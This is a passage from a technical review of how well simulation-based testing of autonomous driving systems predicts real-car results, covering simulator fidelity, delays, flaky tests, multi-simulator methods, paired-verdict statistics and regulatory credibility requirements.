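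The tyres were also under very little strain. At 0.8 metres a second, the highest speed in the study's speed-control test, a car in a bend with a radius of 1.14 metres has a sideways acceleration of about 0.56 m/s². Racing cars reach more than 25 times that. At low acceleration, a tyre's sideways force grows almost in proportion to the angle between the direction it points and the direction it travels. Near the handling limit, where the tyres have almost no grip left, more steering adds little or no sideways force.

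### Vehicle models near the handling limit

Sagmeister, Kounatidis and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing the Impact of Simulation Fidelity on the Evaluation of Autonomous Driving*, measured how much the vehicle model affects simulation results for a full-size car. They used data from a driverless race car that reached 267 km/h at Monza, with sideways accelerations of up to 15 m/s². They ran the car's control software in a simulator, gave it the path it had tried to follow during the recorded lap, and replaced the detailed vehicle model with simpler ones. The software did not have to interpret camera images, so poor rendering could not have caused any of the differences.

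Each model was run 30 times, and the car's greatest sideways distance from its intended path was compared with the value from the real lap. The detailed model was off by about 0.1 metres on average. Ignoring how weight shifts between the wheels during braking and cornering doubled the error to 0.2 metres. Simplifying the tyres, or treating the car as having one front wheel and one rear wheel, produced errors of 0.3 to 0.4 metres. Nearly all the models made the car seem to follow its path more accurately than it really had, an error that leads to false confidence.

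The researchers then repeated the lap at different speeds. Most simplifications mattered little in gentle driving, but their effects grew steeply towards the handling limit. A 10% reduction in tyre grip had less effect than any other change in gentle driving, but at high acceleration it changed the car's path over 18 times as much as any of the simplifications. An engineer who checked the simulator only at low speed could therefore miss an incorrect grip value. Rain can reduce a road's grip by far more than 10%.

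There was only one real lap, so the comparisons at other speeds show how far each model departs from the detailed model, not from reality. Sagmeister and colleagues had also fitted the detailed model to recorded driving, which gave it an advantage. But their controller was designed to tolerate differences between the model and the car, and they expect a less robust controller to be more sensitive to the choice of model.

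Even a very detailed simulator can be too inaccurate to decide a close test result. In *High-Fidelity Multi-Body Simulator for Autonomous Racing*, Musiu, Iacovacci and colleagues (2026) modelled the tyres, brakes, suspension and road surface of another driverless race car. Their simulated lap took 58.829 seconds and the real one 58.763. The simulator also reproduced the car's behaviour in a bend where the rear tyres began to slide and the controller steered against the slide.

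The car's sideways distance from its planned path typically differed by 14 centimetres between simulation and reality, but the largest difference was 60 centimetres. This is more than half of the one-metre limit that Ul Haq and colleagues used for lane departures. It could change whether a run counts as a lane departure if the car came within 60 centimetres of that limit.

For ordinary lane keeping at moderate speed, these results are compatible with the finding that sensor data matters more than vehicle motion. They give much less reason to trust a simulated swerve or emergency stop on a wet road, even if the images are perfect.

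### Delays as a separate cause

Even with accurate images and an accurate vehicle model, a simulated test can give the wrong result if commands take effect too early, because real steering motors and engines respond with a delay. *Drifting in the Future* (2026), which describes a controller for a car in a deliberate slide, reports an average delay of 140 milliseconds between the commanded and actual steering angle, and 280 milliseconds for engine torque. At 50 km/h, a car travels almost two metres during the steering delay.

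Most errors in the vehicle model matter less in gentle driving, but Sagmeister and colleagues found that ignoring these delays affected the car's path at low acceleration too. They recommend modeling the delays, even if the model is simple.

The driving network adds a delay of its own. A simulator can pause while the network calculates, whereas a real car keeps moving. *SWIFT* (2026) measures the effect in the CARLA simulator by delaying each command while the car continues with the previous one:

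| Delay | Driving score | Routes completed successfully |
|---|---|---|
| 100 ms | 75.6 | 52% |
| 500 ms | 50.2 | Not given here |
| 1,000 ms | 11.3 | 0.9% |

The images and the vehicle model were the same in every row, so the delay alone explains the sharp drop in performance. A network could pass in a simulator that pauses until the network responds, then fail on a car with a slower computer. An engineer might wrongly blame the camera images for that failure.

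An average delay can also hide the problem. A system that responds in 50 milliseconds 99% of the time and in one second otherwise has an average delay of only about 60 milliseconds. *Bridging the Sim-to-Real Gap under Real-Time Constraints in Autonomous Racing* (2026) argues that the rare longest delays often determine whether a fast car remains stable, and recommends reporting the full range of delays.

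### Separating the causes on full-size cars

Researchers have applied the same approach to full-size cars, although they rarely report matched failure counts. *Dynamic Vehicle-in-the-Loop* (Drechsler, Sharma and colleagues, 2022) connected a real car on an empty track to virtual traffic in CARLA. Both the real car and its simulated version received a perfect list of nearby objects, so differences between them came from the vehicle and its connection to the simulator, not from perception. Across four scenarios at four speeds, the size of the differences depended on speed and scenario complexity. This agrees with the race-car evidence that a check at one speed may not hold at another.

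*XILS Credibility Assessment and Scenario Representativeness Methodology Based on Geometric Similarity Analysis* (2025) concludes that speed has little influence on how well vehicle-in-the-loop tests match real ones, so checking the match at a single speed is enough. But a real car moves in both kinds of test, so this result does not show that a simulated car would be equally accurate at every speed.

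Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II*, also bypassed perception. They gave the open-source driving software Autoware the true positions of virtual vehicles while it drove a real Lincoln MKZ around a test track. In one run, a virtual vehicle ran a red light and the Lincoln braked but still hit it. The researchers describe the crashes as consistent with those in full simulation, but do not report how many occurred in each setting. Their description suggests that planning failures found in simulation can also occur in a real car.

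The reverse experiment changes the sensor data and keeps the motion the same. *SaLF* (2025) runs the same driving software on real sensor data from 187 recorded highway sequences and on a simulated copy of that data. It compares the detected objects, the predicted movements of other vehicles and the planned paths, which shows how far a sensor error travels through the software. However, the test is offline, so it cannot show whether the error would cause a crash.

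### Mixed reality on full-size vehicles

Mixed reality lets engineers stage a collision without endangering anyone. The company Waabi uses it to test self-driving trucks. Its *Mixed reality testing pushes the boundaries of AV safety* describes a simulator that alters the truck's live sensor readings within a few milliseconds. Published comparisons between mixed reality tests and tests with real obstacles are harder to find.

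*Sim-on-Wheels* (Shen, Chandaka and colleagues, 2023) tested a two-seat electric vehicle with a real obstacle in its path, then with a virtual copy in the same position. The vehicle stopped without a collision in both cases, but its final positions differed by 1.09 metres on average. With less room to stop, a difference of that size could lead to a collision in one test but not the other.

Blending in the virtual objects also takes time. Shen and colleagues report that it increased the delay between camera and command by 18% to 21%, but their figures give those percentages as shares of the total delay. Relative to the delay without blending, the increase was 23% to 28%, or roughly 70 to 100 milliseconds. Mixed reality can therefore make the system react late when it would have reacted in time to a real obstacle.

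The virtual objects may also appear in slightly the wrong place. Lambertenghi and colleagues measured this on the Donkey Car by dividing the area where the virtual and real obstacles overlapped in the image by the total area they covered, so a perfect match would score 1. A single obstacle 120 centimetres ahead scored 0.90, but two obstacles at 160 centimetres scored 0.29. Good results with one obstacle straight ahead may therefore not extend to a crowded junction.

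To limit the number of physical tests, Lambertenghi and colleagues propose starting in full simulation and replaying the critical or failed cases with a real car. In their experiments, replaying only the failures in mixed reality would have exposed all five false alarms but none of the seven real failures, because all seven came from scenarios that the system had passed in simulation. To find such failures, an engineer also has to replay some of the passed scenarios, particularly those with unfamiliar surroundings or obstacles that appear late.

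## When simulators disagree with each other and with themselves

Before trying a simulated failure on a physical car, an engineer can repeat the test more cheaply in the same simulator or a different one. If the failure disappears, it may have come from a quirk of one simulator or one run, so it is less likely to transfer to a real car. Failures often disappear in this way, even when two simulators show almost the same scene. It is less clear how much an engineer learns when two simulators agree.

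### The same pedestrian in two simulators

In *Digital Twins Are Not Monozygotic* (2020), Borg, Ben Abdessalem and colleagues tested PeVi, an industrial system that warns drivers about pedestrians but does not brake. They used two commercial simulators, Pro-SiVIC and PreScan. Ul Haq and colleagues also used PreScan to test their steering networks. In every PeVi test, a car drives along a straight street while a pedestrian crosses from the right. Only the car's speed and the pedestrian's starting position, direction and speed vary. Borg and colleagues removed buildings and shadows to make the scenes alike in both simulators, but small differences remained, such as the pedestrian's clothes and running style.

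In each simulator, a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly combines and alters the most promising tests, searched for dangerous encounters. This produced 400 tests per simulator. A test failed if the car came within a metre of the pedestrian, or within half a second of a collision, and PeVi did not detect the pedestrian. The researchers then ran each set of tests in the other simulator:

| Simulator that produced the tests | Result there | Tests | Failed in the other simulator |
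|---|---|---|---|
| PreScan | Failed | 229 | 78 (34%) |
| PreScan | Passed | 171 | 38 (22%) |
| Pro-SiVIC | Failed | 236 | 212 (90%) |
| Pro-SiVIC | Passed | 164 | 0 |

Among the tests from PreScan, a failure in PreScan was only a weak sign that the test would also fail in Pro-SiVIC, but among the tests from Pro-SiVIC, the two simulators agreed 94% of the time. How often one simulator reproduces another's results therefore depends on which tests an engineer runs.

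Most of the failures that disappeared in Pro-SiVIC did so because of differences in movement. Of the 151 tests that failed in PreScan but passed in Pro-SiVIC, PeVi detected the pedestrian in 45. In the other 106, the car never came within a metre of the pedestrian, although at least 102 of these tests had ended in a collision in PreScan. A slight difference in timing could cause this, because at 72 km/h a car 4.5 metres long passes any given point in less than a quarter of a second.

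The results from the two simulators also suggested different weaknesses. In PreScan, 181 of the 229 failures happened when the car was travelling faster than 68 km/h. In Pro-SiVIC, most failures depended on the pedestrian's direction and speed. The only consistent finding was that every test at 72 km/h or more failed in both simulators.

Borg and colleagues recommend using more than one simulator and choosing search goals that depend as little as possible on a simulator's sensor models. The estimated time to collision, which depends on those models, differed by more than 3.5 seconds in almost half of the tests moved from Pro-SiVIC to PreScan. The researchers did not test PeVi on a road, so the 151 unconfirmed failures could be false alarms from PreScan or real failures that Pro-SiVIC missed.

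### Identical tests with different results

A test is flaky if repeated runs can produce different verdicts. *Delta Debugging for Cyber-Physical Systems with Flaky Test Executions* (2026) lists physics calculations, image rendering and concurrency among the causes. Concurrency means parts of a program run at the same time and may finish in a different order on each run. An image may therefore reach the driving network slightly later in one run than in another.

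Amini, Naseri and Nejati (2023), in *Evaluating the Impact of Flaky Simulators on Testing Autonomous Driving Systems*, measured flakiness in five test setups. They generated 1,000 random tests for each, or 100 for the slow Transfuser setup, and ran every test ten times. They fixed the random settings that they could control, so the repeated runs should have been identical. The table shows the share of tests whose verdict changed, for each of four requirements:

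| Driving system | Simulator and scene | Stay in lane | Avoid vehicles | Avoid fixed objects | Reach destination |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CARLA's autopilot | CARLA, town | 6% | 7% | 16% | 4% |
| Pylot (modular, with DNNs) | CARLA, town | 1% | 6% | 0% | 0% |
| Transfuser (end-to-end DNN) | CARLA, town | 40% | 4% | 0% | 0% |
| BeamNG's autopilot | BeamNG, town | 67% | 74% | 33% | 23% |
| BeamNG's autopilot | BeamNG, empty one-lane road | 1% | Not tested | Not tested | Not tested |

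Amini and colleagues suggest that lane-keeping verdicts changed more often for Transfuser than for Pylot because Transfuser's single network turns small image differences directly into different commands. Pylot has a separate controller that can correct some of them.

Estimates of flakiness from other work also vary widely. *Machine Learning-based Test Selection for Simulation-based Testing of Self-driving Cars Software* (2022) reports that 1% to 5% of its tests were flaky. *Empirically evaluating flaky tests for autonomous driving systems in simulated environments* (Osikowicz, McMinn and Shin, 2025) found that about a third of the scenarios it ran in CARLA were potentially flaky, according to *Detecting and Mitigating Flakiness in REST API Fuzzing* (2026).

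The 1% rate on an empty road is encouraging for lane-keeping studies, but it comes from the simulator's own autopilot, not a neural network that uses camera images.

Flaky failures may still be genuine. Amini and colleagues watched videos of 40 flaky tests and saw a physically impossible event in only one, where the streets disappeared. In 11 others, a vehicle became unstable, for example by spinning. In the remaining 28, every run looked plausible, even when the car hit another vehicle in some runs and missed it in others. Real tests can also vary between runs, as Fremont and colleagues' track tests did. Lambertenghi and colleagues therefore treat flakiness as an obstacle to measuring the reality gap rather than as part of it.

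Suppose a test fails in 30% of runs both in the simulator and on the real car. Although the failure rates match exactly, a single run in each setting would give the same result only 58% of the time (0.3² + 0.7²), and only 30% of the simulated failures would recur on the car. Researchers therefore need to repeat the test in both settings and compare the failure rates.

### How flaky tests affect a search for failures

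Most search methods run each test once and use its score to choose the next tests, so one unusual run can hide a failure or send the search in the wrong direction. To measure the effect, Amini and colleagues compared two versions of a random search, one that ran each test once and one that ran each test ten times and kept the worst score. When they tested Pylot on the requirement to avoid vehicles, the single-run version found 19 failures in 1,000 tests and the ten-run version found 66. On average, a test that could fail therefore did so in roughly three runs out of ten.

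Some of the other results are harder to trust. For CARLA's autopilot and fixed objects, the single-run search found 122 failures and the ten-run search found 888. The difference of 766 is far larger than the 163 flaky tests the researchers counted among 1,000 tests of the same kind. For BeamNG's autopilot in the town, the number of flaky tests equals the number of tests that failed at least once in ten runs, so the researchers may have counted some consistent failures as flaky. That would make BeamNG look less reliable than it is.

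Keeping the worst of ten runs finds more failures but hides how often each one occurs. A test with a 10% chance of failing has a 65% chance of failing at least once in ten runs, and would then look the same as a test that always fails. Repeating every test also takes a lot of simulation time. Amini and colleagues reduced the number of runs with a classifier that predicts from a test's first run whether its score is likely to vary. With Pylot, the number fell from 10,000 to 3,631. The search found worse scores than with single runs, but not as bad as with ten runs per test.

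### Digital siblings

Companies that lack an accurate digital twin of their car may have access to several general-purpose simulators. Biagiola, Stocco and colleagues (2023), in *Two is Better Than One*, call a pair of these "digital siblings" and combine their results to predict failures on the twin. They chose BeamNG, which models a car as points connected by springs, and Udacity's simulator, which models it as a rigid body. The method works as follows:

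1. Train a lane-keeping network on equal numbers of images from both simulators and the twin.
2. In each simulator, search for roads on which the car comes close to leaving its lane or does leave it. Sort the roads into cells of a grid according to their number of bends and sharpest curve.
3. Run each simulator's roads in the other simulator.
4. Calculate the share of roads in each cell that failed in each simulator.
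5. Multiply the two shares to get the cell's combined score.

If 80% of the roads in a cell fail in BeamNG and 50% fail in Udacity, the combined score is 0.4. If none fail in Udacity, the score is 0.

The score can rank cells but is not a failure probability. If both simulators correctly showed that half of the roads in a cell fail, the score would be 0.25. It can also hide disagreement over individual roads. If two of a cell's four roads fail only in BeamNG and the other two fail only in Udacity, the score is again 0.25.

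To test the method, Biagiola and colleagues ran the same roads in the Donkey Car simulator, which served as the twin. They tested three network designs. One copy of each used ordinary simulator images, and the other used images that CycleGAN had translated to resemble photographs of a physical track. The table shows how strongly each predictor correlated with the failure rates on the twin:

| Network | Images | BeamNG | Udacity | Combined |
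|---|---|---|---|---|
| DAVE-2 | Simulated | 0.650 | 0.583 | 0.710 |
| Chauffeur | Simulated | 0.733 | 0.588 | 0.700 |
| Epoch | Simulated | 0.561 | 0.428 | 0.571 |
| DAVE-2 | Translated | 0.391 | 0.377 | 0.457 |
| Chauffeur | Translated | 0.417 | 0.337 | 0.422 |
| Epoch | Translated | 0.469 | 0.521 | 0.450 |

The combined score did best in four of the six comparisons, but the gain was small, with an average correlation of 0.55, compared with 0.54 for BeamNG and 0.47 for Udacity. The main benefit is protection against choosing the worse simulator, which an engineer cannot easily identify without a twin. When the predictor was the car's greatest distance from the lane centre instead of its failures, BeamNG alone had a higher correlation than the combination in all six comparisons.

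The twin is also an imperfect stand-in for the physical Donkey Car, as the paired tests in *Mind the Gap!* showed.

### Searching in two simulators at once

Digital siblings can waste search time on failures that occur in only one simulator, because the two searches run separately. Sorokin, Biagiola and Stocco (2025), in *Simulator Ensembles for Trustworthy Autonomous Driving Systems Testing*, propose MultiSim, which runs every test in two simulators during the search:

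1. Generate 20 random roads, each defined by five angles and five segment lengths.
2. Let the network drive each road in both simulators, and record the car's largest cross-track error (XTE) in each.
3. Favour roads with a large XTE in both simulators, a small difference between the two values, and a shape unlike those of earlier roads.
4. Combine and alter the favoured roads, replace some of the weaker ones with random roads, and return to step 2 until the time runs out.
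5. Keep the roads on which the XTE exceeded 2.2 metres in both simulators.

The researchers paired BeamNG, Udacity and the Donkey Car simulator in every combination and checked each pair's failures in the third simulator. They took three failing roads from each cell of a grid like the one for digital siblings, ran each road five times in the third simulator, and called a failure "valid" if the network failed all five runs. This rule is strict for flaky tests, since a road that fails in 90% of runs would meet it only 59% of the time.

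The MultiSim study tested three lane-keeping networks: DAVE-2, a vision transformer (ViT) and TCP, which also receives a planned path. On average, 70% of MultiSim's failures were valid, compared with 65% for digital siblings and 47% for a search in one simulator. The comparison with the single-simulator search is biased towards MultiSim, because a failure from that search had to recur in two more simulators to count as valid, while a MultiSim failure had already occurred in two and had to recur in only one more. The comparison with digital siblings is fairer, and there MultiSim's advantage in validity was small, but it found up to 3.4 times as many valid failures on average.

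The choice of simulators often mattered more than the choice of method. With BeamNG and Donkey, 99% of failures were valid for DAVE-2 and 98% for ViT, but only 26% for TCP. With BeamNG and Udacity, 55% were valid for DAVE-2 and 80% for TCP.

The 99% is less impressive than it looks. The third simulator in that case was Udacity, whose car could not steer as sharply as the others. Sorokin and colleagues suggest that this may explain both why Udacity produced many failures of its own and why it seemed so reliable as a check. A simulator whose car fails on most difficult roads will confirm most failures found on those roads, whether or not they are real.

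MultiSim could also skip roads on which a trained classifier predicted that BeamNG and Donkey would disagree. This raised the number of valid failures by 38% on average, but nearly all of the gain came from TCP, where the number rose from 4.1 to 8.3 per search. The predicted disagreements were mostly on borderline roads, between clear passes and clear failures. Skipping these roads saves time, but on them even a small difference between the simulated and real car could change whether the car passes.

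### What agreement implies about a real car

None of these experiments on disagreement, flakiness or combined simulators ran tests on a physical car. Borg and colleagues compared two simulators, and Amini and colleagues compared repeated runs in the same simulator. Biagiola and colleagues used a simulated twin as their reference, and Sorokin and colleagues used a third simulator. Their results show whether failures carry over between simulators, but applying those results to a real car requires a further inference.

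The strength of that inference depends on whether the simulators make the same mistakes. Let π be the share of tests that would fail on the real car. Let *s* be the probability that both simulators fail a test that the real car would fail, and *f* the probability that both fail a test that the real car would pass. The share of joint failures that are real is

$$P(\text{real failure}\mid\text{both fail}) = \frac{\pi s}{\pi s+(1-\pi)f}$$

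In an invented example, the real car would fail 200 of 1,000 tests. Each of two simulators reproduces 80% of these failures and gives false alarms on 20% of the other 800 tests. If the simulators are independent, a mistake in one does not make the same mistake more likely in the other. In the correlated version of the example, the second simulator repeats 90% of the real failures found by the first and 60% of its false alarms.

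| | One simulator | Two independent simulators | Two correlated simulators |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real failures found (in both, if two) | 160 | 128 | 144 |
| False alarms (in both, if two) | 160 | 32 | 96 |
| Share of these failures that are real | 50% | 80% | 60% |
| Real failures that no simulator finds | 40 | 8 | 24 |
| Tests on which the simulators agree | Not applicable | 68% | 84% |

If 50% of the failures that one simulator reports are real, that share rises to 80% when two independent simulators both report a failure, but only to 60% when the two are correlated. The correlated pair agrees more often, so an engineer who chose a pair for its high agreement would choose the less informative one. A pass from both simulators is also less reassuring with the correlated pair, because both miss 24 real failures, compared with 8 for the independent pair.

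Shared software may make simulators' results correlate, but a shared engine does not guarantee similar results. Udacity and Donkey both use the Unity game engine and rigid-body physics, yet BeamNG predicted failures in Donkey better than Udacity did in five of the six comparisons.

Simulators built with different software can still produce the same errors. The same network usually drives in all of them, and Sorokin and colleagues gave all three simulators the same plain scenery, with an asphalt road, green grass and sunny weather. In the 2025 model-car experiments, simulated images caused false alarms, and a second simulator with artificial-looking images could easily have produced the same ones.

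Requiring agreement also discards real failures. With the independent pair in the example, 64 of the 200 real failures appear in only one simulator. This can happen when one simulator models the cause of a failure better. According to Borg and colleagues, PreScan concentrates on vehicle physics and Pro-SiVIC on sensors, so a failure that depends on a subtle sensor effect might appear only in Pro-SiVIC. Digital siblings would give a group of such failures a low score, and MultiSim would omit them from its results. An engineer can still start testing on a physical car with the failures found in both simulators, but should reserve some tests for failures found in only one, especially if that simulator models the suspected cause in more detail.

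## How simulation results are used as evidence about real cars

Engineers can run the same tests in simulation and on a real car, then compare the results to judge how far to trust simulated tests that nobody has repeated on a car. The number and kind of tests they need to compare depend on what they want to claim. One crash on a test track can confirm a fault, but it is almost useless for estimating how often the car will crash in traffic.

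### The table of paired verdicts

Each paired test has one of four results, so a paired study should report four counts:

| | Real car failed | Real car passed |
|---|---|---|
| **Simulated car failed** | *a* (failure transferred) | *b* (false alarm) |
| **Simulated car passed** | *c* (false confidence) | *d* (pass in both) |

Overall agreement, (*a* + *d*) divided by the number of tests, is not enough to judge a simulator. If a real car fails 10 of 100 tests, a broken simulator in which every test passes agrees with the real results in 90% of tests but finds none of the failures.

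Like transfer rates, the rates of false alarms and false confidence can be shares of the simulated verdicts or of the real ones. For the network in the earlier example, which failed 40 of 100 tests in both settings, 10 only in simulation and 20 only in reality, and passed the other 30, the four rates are:

| Rate | Formula | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated failures that are false alarms | *b* / (*a* + *b*) | 20% |
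| Real passes that fail in simulation | *b* / (*b* + *d*) | 25% |
| Simulated passes that hide a real failure | *c* / (*c* + *d*) | 40% |
| Real failures that simulation misses | *c* / (*a* + *c*) | 33% |

An engineer interpreting a new simulation result needs to know how often simulated failures are false alarms and how often simulated passes hide real failures. Both rates depend heavily on how hard the tests are. Suppose the same network faces 1,000 easier tests and fails only 50 of them in reality, while simulation still detects about two-thirds of real failures and gives false alarms on about a quarter of the tests the network really passes. Simulation then finds about 33 of the 50 failures and gives about 238 false alarms. Now 88% of the simulated failures are false alarms, and only 2% of the simulated passes hide a real failure. Using the original rates of 20% and 40% would greatly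 underestimate the first and overestimate the second.

The second and fourth rates can also change, because a small simulation error is more likely to reverse a close result. Lambertenghi and colleagues therefore recommend that paired studies separate routine scenarios from those near the pass limit. They also recommend using the same driving system and pass criterion in both settings, and allowing for variation between repeated runs.

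Small studies should report the uncertainty of their rates. Ten false alarms among 50 simulated failures are compatible with a true rate from about 11% to 33%. Even if none of 20 tests that pass in simulation fails on the real car, the true rate of false confidence could still be as high as 14%.

### What each use of a simulated result requires

Lambertenghi and colleagues distinguish four uses of simulation: finding failures, comparing versions of a system, deciding whether a system passes, and estimating its risk on the road.

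Finding failures is the use of simulation that requires the least evidence. The engineer repeats a simulated failure on the car, and if it happens again for the same reason, the fault is real. The tests don't have to be typical of everyday driving, and a fairly high share of false alarms is tolerable if checking them takes little effort. But the engineer can't conclude anything from the search about failures it did not find.

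An engineer can use a simulator to compare two versions of a network even if the simulated failure rates are wrong, provided they are wrong by the same amount for both versions. The comparison is unreliable if one version handles the simulator's peculiarities better, perhaps because it was trained there. Measuring the difference on real cars alone is expensive. A team would need about 680 independent tests of each version to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between failure rates of 10% and 15%.

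A pass in simulation is stronger evidence about the real car when the simulation error is small compared with the safety margin. The racing simulator's largest sideways error was 60 centimetres. If the limit is one metre, a car that strays 30 centimetres in simulation would probably also pass on the road, but one that strays 90 centimetres might fail. Lambertenghi and colleagues suggest treating such close results as unresolved until physical tests settle them.

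Estimating a crash rate requires the most evidence, because the engineer also has to know how often each situation occurs. Suppose a network fails 20% of the time in fog and 0.1% of the time in clear weather, and 1% of driving takes place in fog. Its overall failure rate is about 0.3%. On a test set that is half fog, the measured rate would be about 10%, even with a perfect simulator. Searches for failures produce even less typical test sets. For a driver-assistance system, the estimate also has to account for the driver, who may correct a lane departure before it causes a crash.

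### Correcting a real average with simulation

To estimate an average, engineers can combine a few real tests with many simulated ones. *Sim2Val* (Luo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) does this with control variates, a standard statistical method for making an estimate more precise.

The engineer needs *n* situations with both a real result *F* and a simulated result *G*, and *k* further situations with only a simulated result. The estimate of the real average is

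$$\hat{\mu} = \bar{F}_{\mathrm{paired}} + \beta\left(\bar{G}_{\mathrm{extra}}-\bar{G}_{\mathrm{paired}}\right)$$

where each bar means an average. The term in brackets shows whether the paired situations were unusually easy or hard by the simulator's standards. The factor β converts this difference into the expected difference in the real results.

In an invented example, a car drives 100 real roads, and its greatest distance from the lane centre on each road averages 40 centimetres. In simulation, the average is 30 centimetres on the same 100 roads and 34 on a very large number of others, so the 100 roads seem a little easier than most. With β = 0.9, the corrected estimate of the real-world average is 40 + 0.9 × (34 − 30) = 43.6 centimetres.

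The simulated distances in this example are 10 centimetres too short on the paired roads, but a constant error of this kind does no harm because it cancels out in the subtraction. The method requires only that the simulated results rise and fall with the real ones. With the best choice of β, the variance of the estimate is

$$\mathrm{Var}(\hat{\mu}) = \frac{\mathrm{Var}(F)}{n}\left(1-\frac{k}{k+n}\,\rho^{2}\right)$$

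where ρ is the correlation between the real and simulated results. Without simulation, the variance would be Var(*F*)/*n*. The table shows how many real tests it would take to match the precision of 100 pairs:

| Correlation | With 100 extra simulations | With 1,000 | With unlimited simulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 105 | 109 | 110 |
| 0.5 | 114 | 129 | 133 |
| 0.8 | 147 | 239 | 278 |
| 0.95 | 182 | 557 | 1,026 |

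Because the formula squares the correlation, a moderate correlation helps surprisingly little. At 0.5, even unlimited simulation is worth only 33 more real tests.

The method also works for pass/fail verdicts, with a failure counted as 1 and a pass as 0. The example with 40, 10, 20 and 30 tests has a correlation of 0.41, so unlimited simulation would make its 100 real tests only as precise as 120 without simulation, even though 80% of the simulator's failures recur in the real tests. The paired model-car tests with corrupted images have a correlation of about 0.63, so with unlimited simulation each real test would be worth about 1.7 without it.

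### How Sim2Val performed

Luo and colleagues tried the method on real driving at intersections. They used 138 recorded events in which the car drove itself, a simulated copy of each, and 781 further simulations. The simulator was a neural reconstruction of the recorded scenes.

For the distance to the nearest other vehicle, simulation reduced the variance of the average by 83%. The standard error fell from about 1.0 to 0.4 (presumably in metres). Getting the same precision without simulation would have taken 807 real events. A perfect correlation between simulated and real results would have raised that number only to 919, with each of the 781 extra simulations counting as one more real event. On curved roads, with 75 pairs, the reduction in variance was 70%.

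The correlations were above 0.9, much higher than in the model-car tests. One likely reason is that each simulation copied a particular drive, including its traffic. If another car passed two metres away in the recording, it probably passed at about the same distance in the simulation. A high correlation for this distance therefore does not show that the simulator would reproduce a steering failure.

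The results were much weaker for a four-legged robot. The simulated and real errors in its walking speed had a correlation of only 0.07, and 400 extra simulations reduced the variance by just 0.3%. Luo and colleagues then trained a function to predict the real error from the simulated one and the commanded speed. This raised the correlation to 0.62, but it used up 50 of the 200 pairs, which then couldn't contribute to the estimate. The variance was about 6% lower than without simulation.

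According to the article, matching this small improvement would have taken 38% more real tests. But variance is inversely proportional to the number of tests, so about 6% more would have been enough. The 38% seems to come from comparing 200 tests with 145 and leaving out the 50 used for training.

Offline scores that take little compute can be used in the same way as simulated results. In the nuPlan simulator, Luo and colleagues used offline scores to estimate an average closed-loop score in traffic near long vehicles. The offline and closed-loop scores had a correlation of 0.79, and 350 closed-loop runs gave the same precision as 715 without the offline scores. Engineers can therefore use offline scores to reduce the number of closed-loop runs, even if they can't trust an offline score to replace any particular run.

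### When the correction misleads

The formula assumes that the paired tests and the extra simulations are independent random samples of the same situations, and that those situations represent the driving the engineer wants to know about. Luo and colleagues acknowledge that real data collection often favours interesting or dangerous situations.

Running more simulations doesn't make up for an unrepresentative set of paired real and simulated tests. Suppose all the real tests took place on dry roads, but half of the extra simulations are in the rain. The correction then assumes that simulated and real driving are related in the same way on wet roads as on dry ones. If the simulator underestimates how much a wet road affects the car, the estimate will be too optimistic. Its confidence interval will also be too narrow, because the formula doesn't account for the lack of real tests on wet roads.

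Reconstructed drives can introduce a less obvious mismatch. If the network under test drove the car in the paired recordings, the simulated car should stay close to the recorded path, where the rendered images are most accurate. If a person drove in the extra recordings, the network may steer the simulated car onto a different path, where the images are less accurate. The extra simulations would then differ from the paired ones even if the roads were equally difficult.

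The method also estimates only an average. A car that usually keeps well clear of other vehicles but occasionally hits one can still have a large average distance from them. An engineer could instead estimate the average number of crashes per trip, but if none of 100 paired trips ends in a crash, the data cannot show how simulated crashes relate to real ones.

Retraining the network is another reason to collect new pairs. Lambertenghi and colleagues point out that a change to the driving system, a sensor or the simulator can invalidate earlier comparisons for some claims but not others. They call for methods that identify which tests to repeat, so that a team doesn't have to repeat them all or assume that nothing has changed.

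### What published studies measure

Few studies of the reality gap report the paired verdicts that these calculations require. Of the 235 studies in Lambertenghi and colleagues' October 2026 mapping, 179 propose ways to reduce the gap, but only 132 make a direct or matched comparison. Many of those 132 compare images or sensor readings instead of test results.

The mapping groups metrics into four families, which range from sensor data to safety outcomes. Of the 61 studies that use more than one family, nine use at least three, including three that use all four. Even these studies would have to connect their measurements, for example by changing one property of the images and recording which verdicts change.

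The studies that aim only to reduce the gap between simulation and reality have the weakest evidence. Of these 103, 45 make a direct or matched comparison and 15 have no substantive evaluation. This is a problem for engineers choosing between methods, because a method can improve on an earlier simulator and still leave an error large enough to reverse a test result.

Other researchers can rarely fill in the missing tables, because only seven of the 235 studies released a dataset and 188 released nothing. However, the mapping covers peer-reviewed work in English since 2018 and leaves out industrial reports. Manufacturers may have large collections of paired tests that they have not published.

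### What test engineers trust simulation for

*In the Driver's Seat* (Song, Gao and colleagues, July 2026) reports interviews of about an hour each with nine people who develop or test automated driving systems. They came from nine companies in six countries.

The interviewees use simulation to run large numbers of scenarios and to test situations that are rare or too dangerous to stage. They judge a simulator's accuracy by its purpose, so one that is accurate enough for testing planning or control may be unsuitable for testing perception. They consider lighting, shadows, reflections and sensor behaviour expensive or difficult to reproduce. When testing for hardware faults and communication delays, they add real components or a whole vehicle.

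This division agrees with the 2025 model-car experiments, in which sensor data explained more of the mismatches than vehicle motion did. But the interviews support that result only weakly, because Song and colleagues recorded the engineers' opinions and did not inspect their test data. They also recruited seven of the nine interviewees through existing contacts.

Developers often have to compress or convert a network before it can run on a car's computer, and the converted network may behave differently from the original. One engineer raised this problem, which most paired studies leave out. If a team tests the original in simulation and the converted version on the road, the results could differ because of the conversion, even if the simulator is perfect. To rule this out, the team would have to use the converted network in both tests.

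The interviewees had no established method for deciding when their scenarios were realistic or varied enough. Instead, they combined requirements, measurements and engineering judgement, and time and money sometimes limited how much they tested. They also had no general solution for failures that appear on a vehicle only occasionally and don't recur when someone tries to reproduce them.

### What the UN rules require

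The United Nations has guidelines for assessing automated driving, known as NATM (New Assessment/Test Method), that cover the credibility of virtual test tools. According to Lambertenghi and colleagues, the guidelines recommend comparing virtual tests with physical ones and justifying any conclusion about scenarios that the comparison did not cover.

Similar principles appear in *UN Regulation No 171* (2024) from the UN Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE). The regulation took effect in September 2024 and sets the conditions for approving cars with driver control assistance, meaning systems that continuously help with both steering and speed.

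Annex 5 of the regulation recommends that authorities accept simulation only if the manufacturer has established its credibility. An assessor considers five properties:

- Capability: what the simulation can do, and the associated risks.
- Accuracy: how well it reproduces the target data.
- Correctness: whether its data and algorithms are sound.
- Usability: whether the people who use it have suitable training and procedures.
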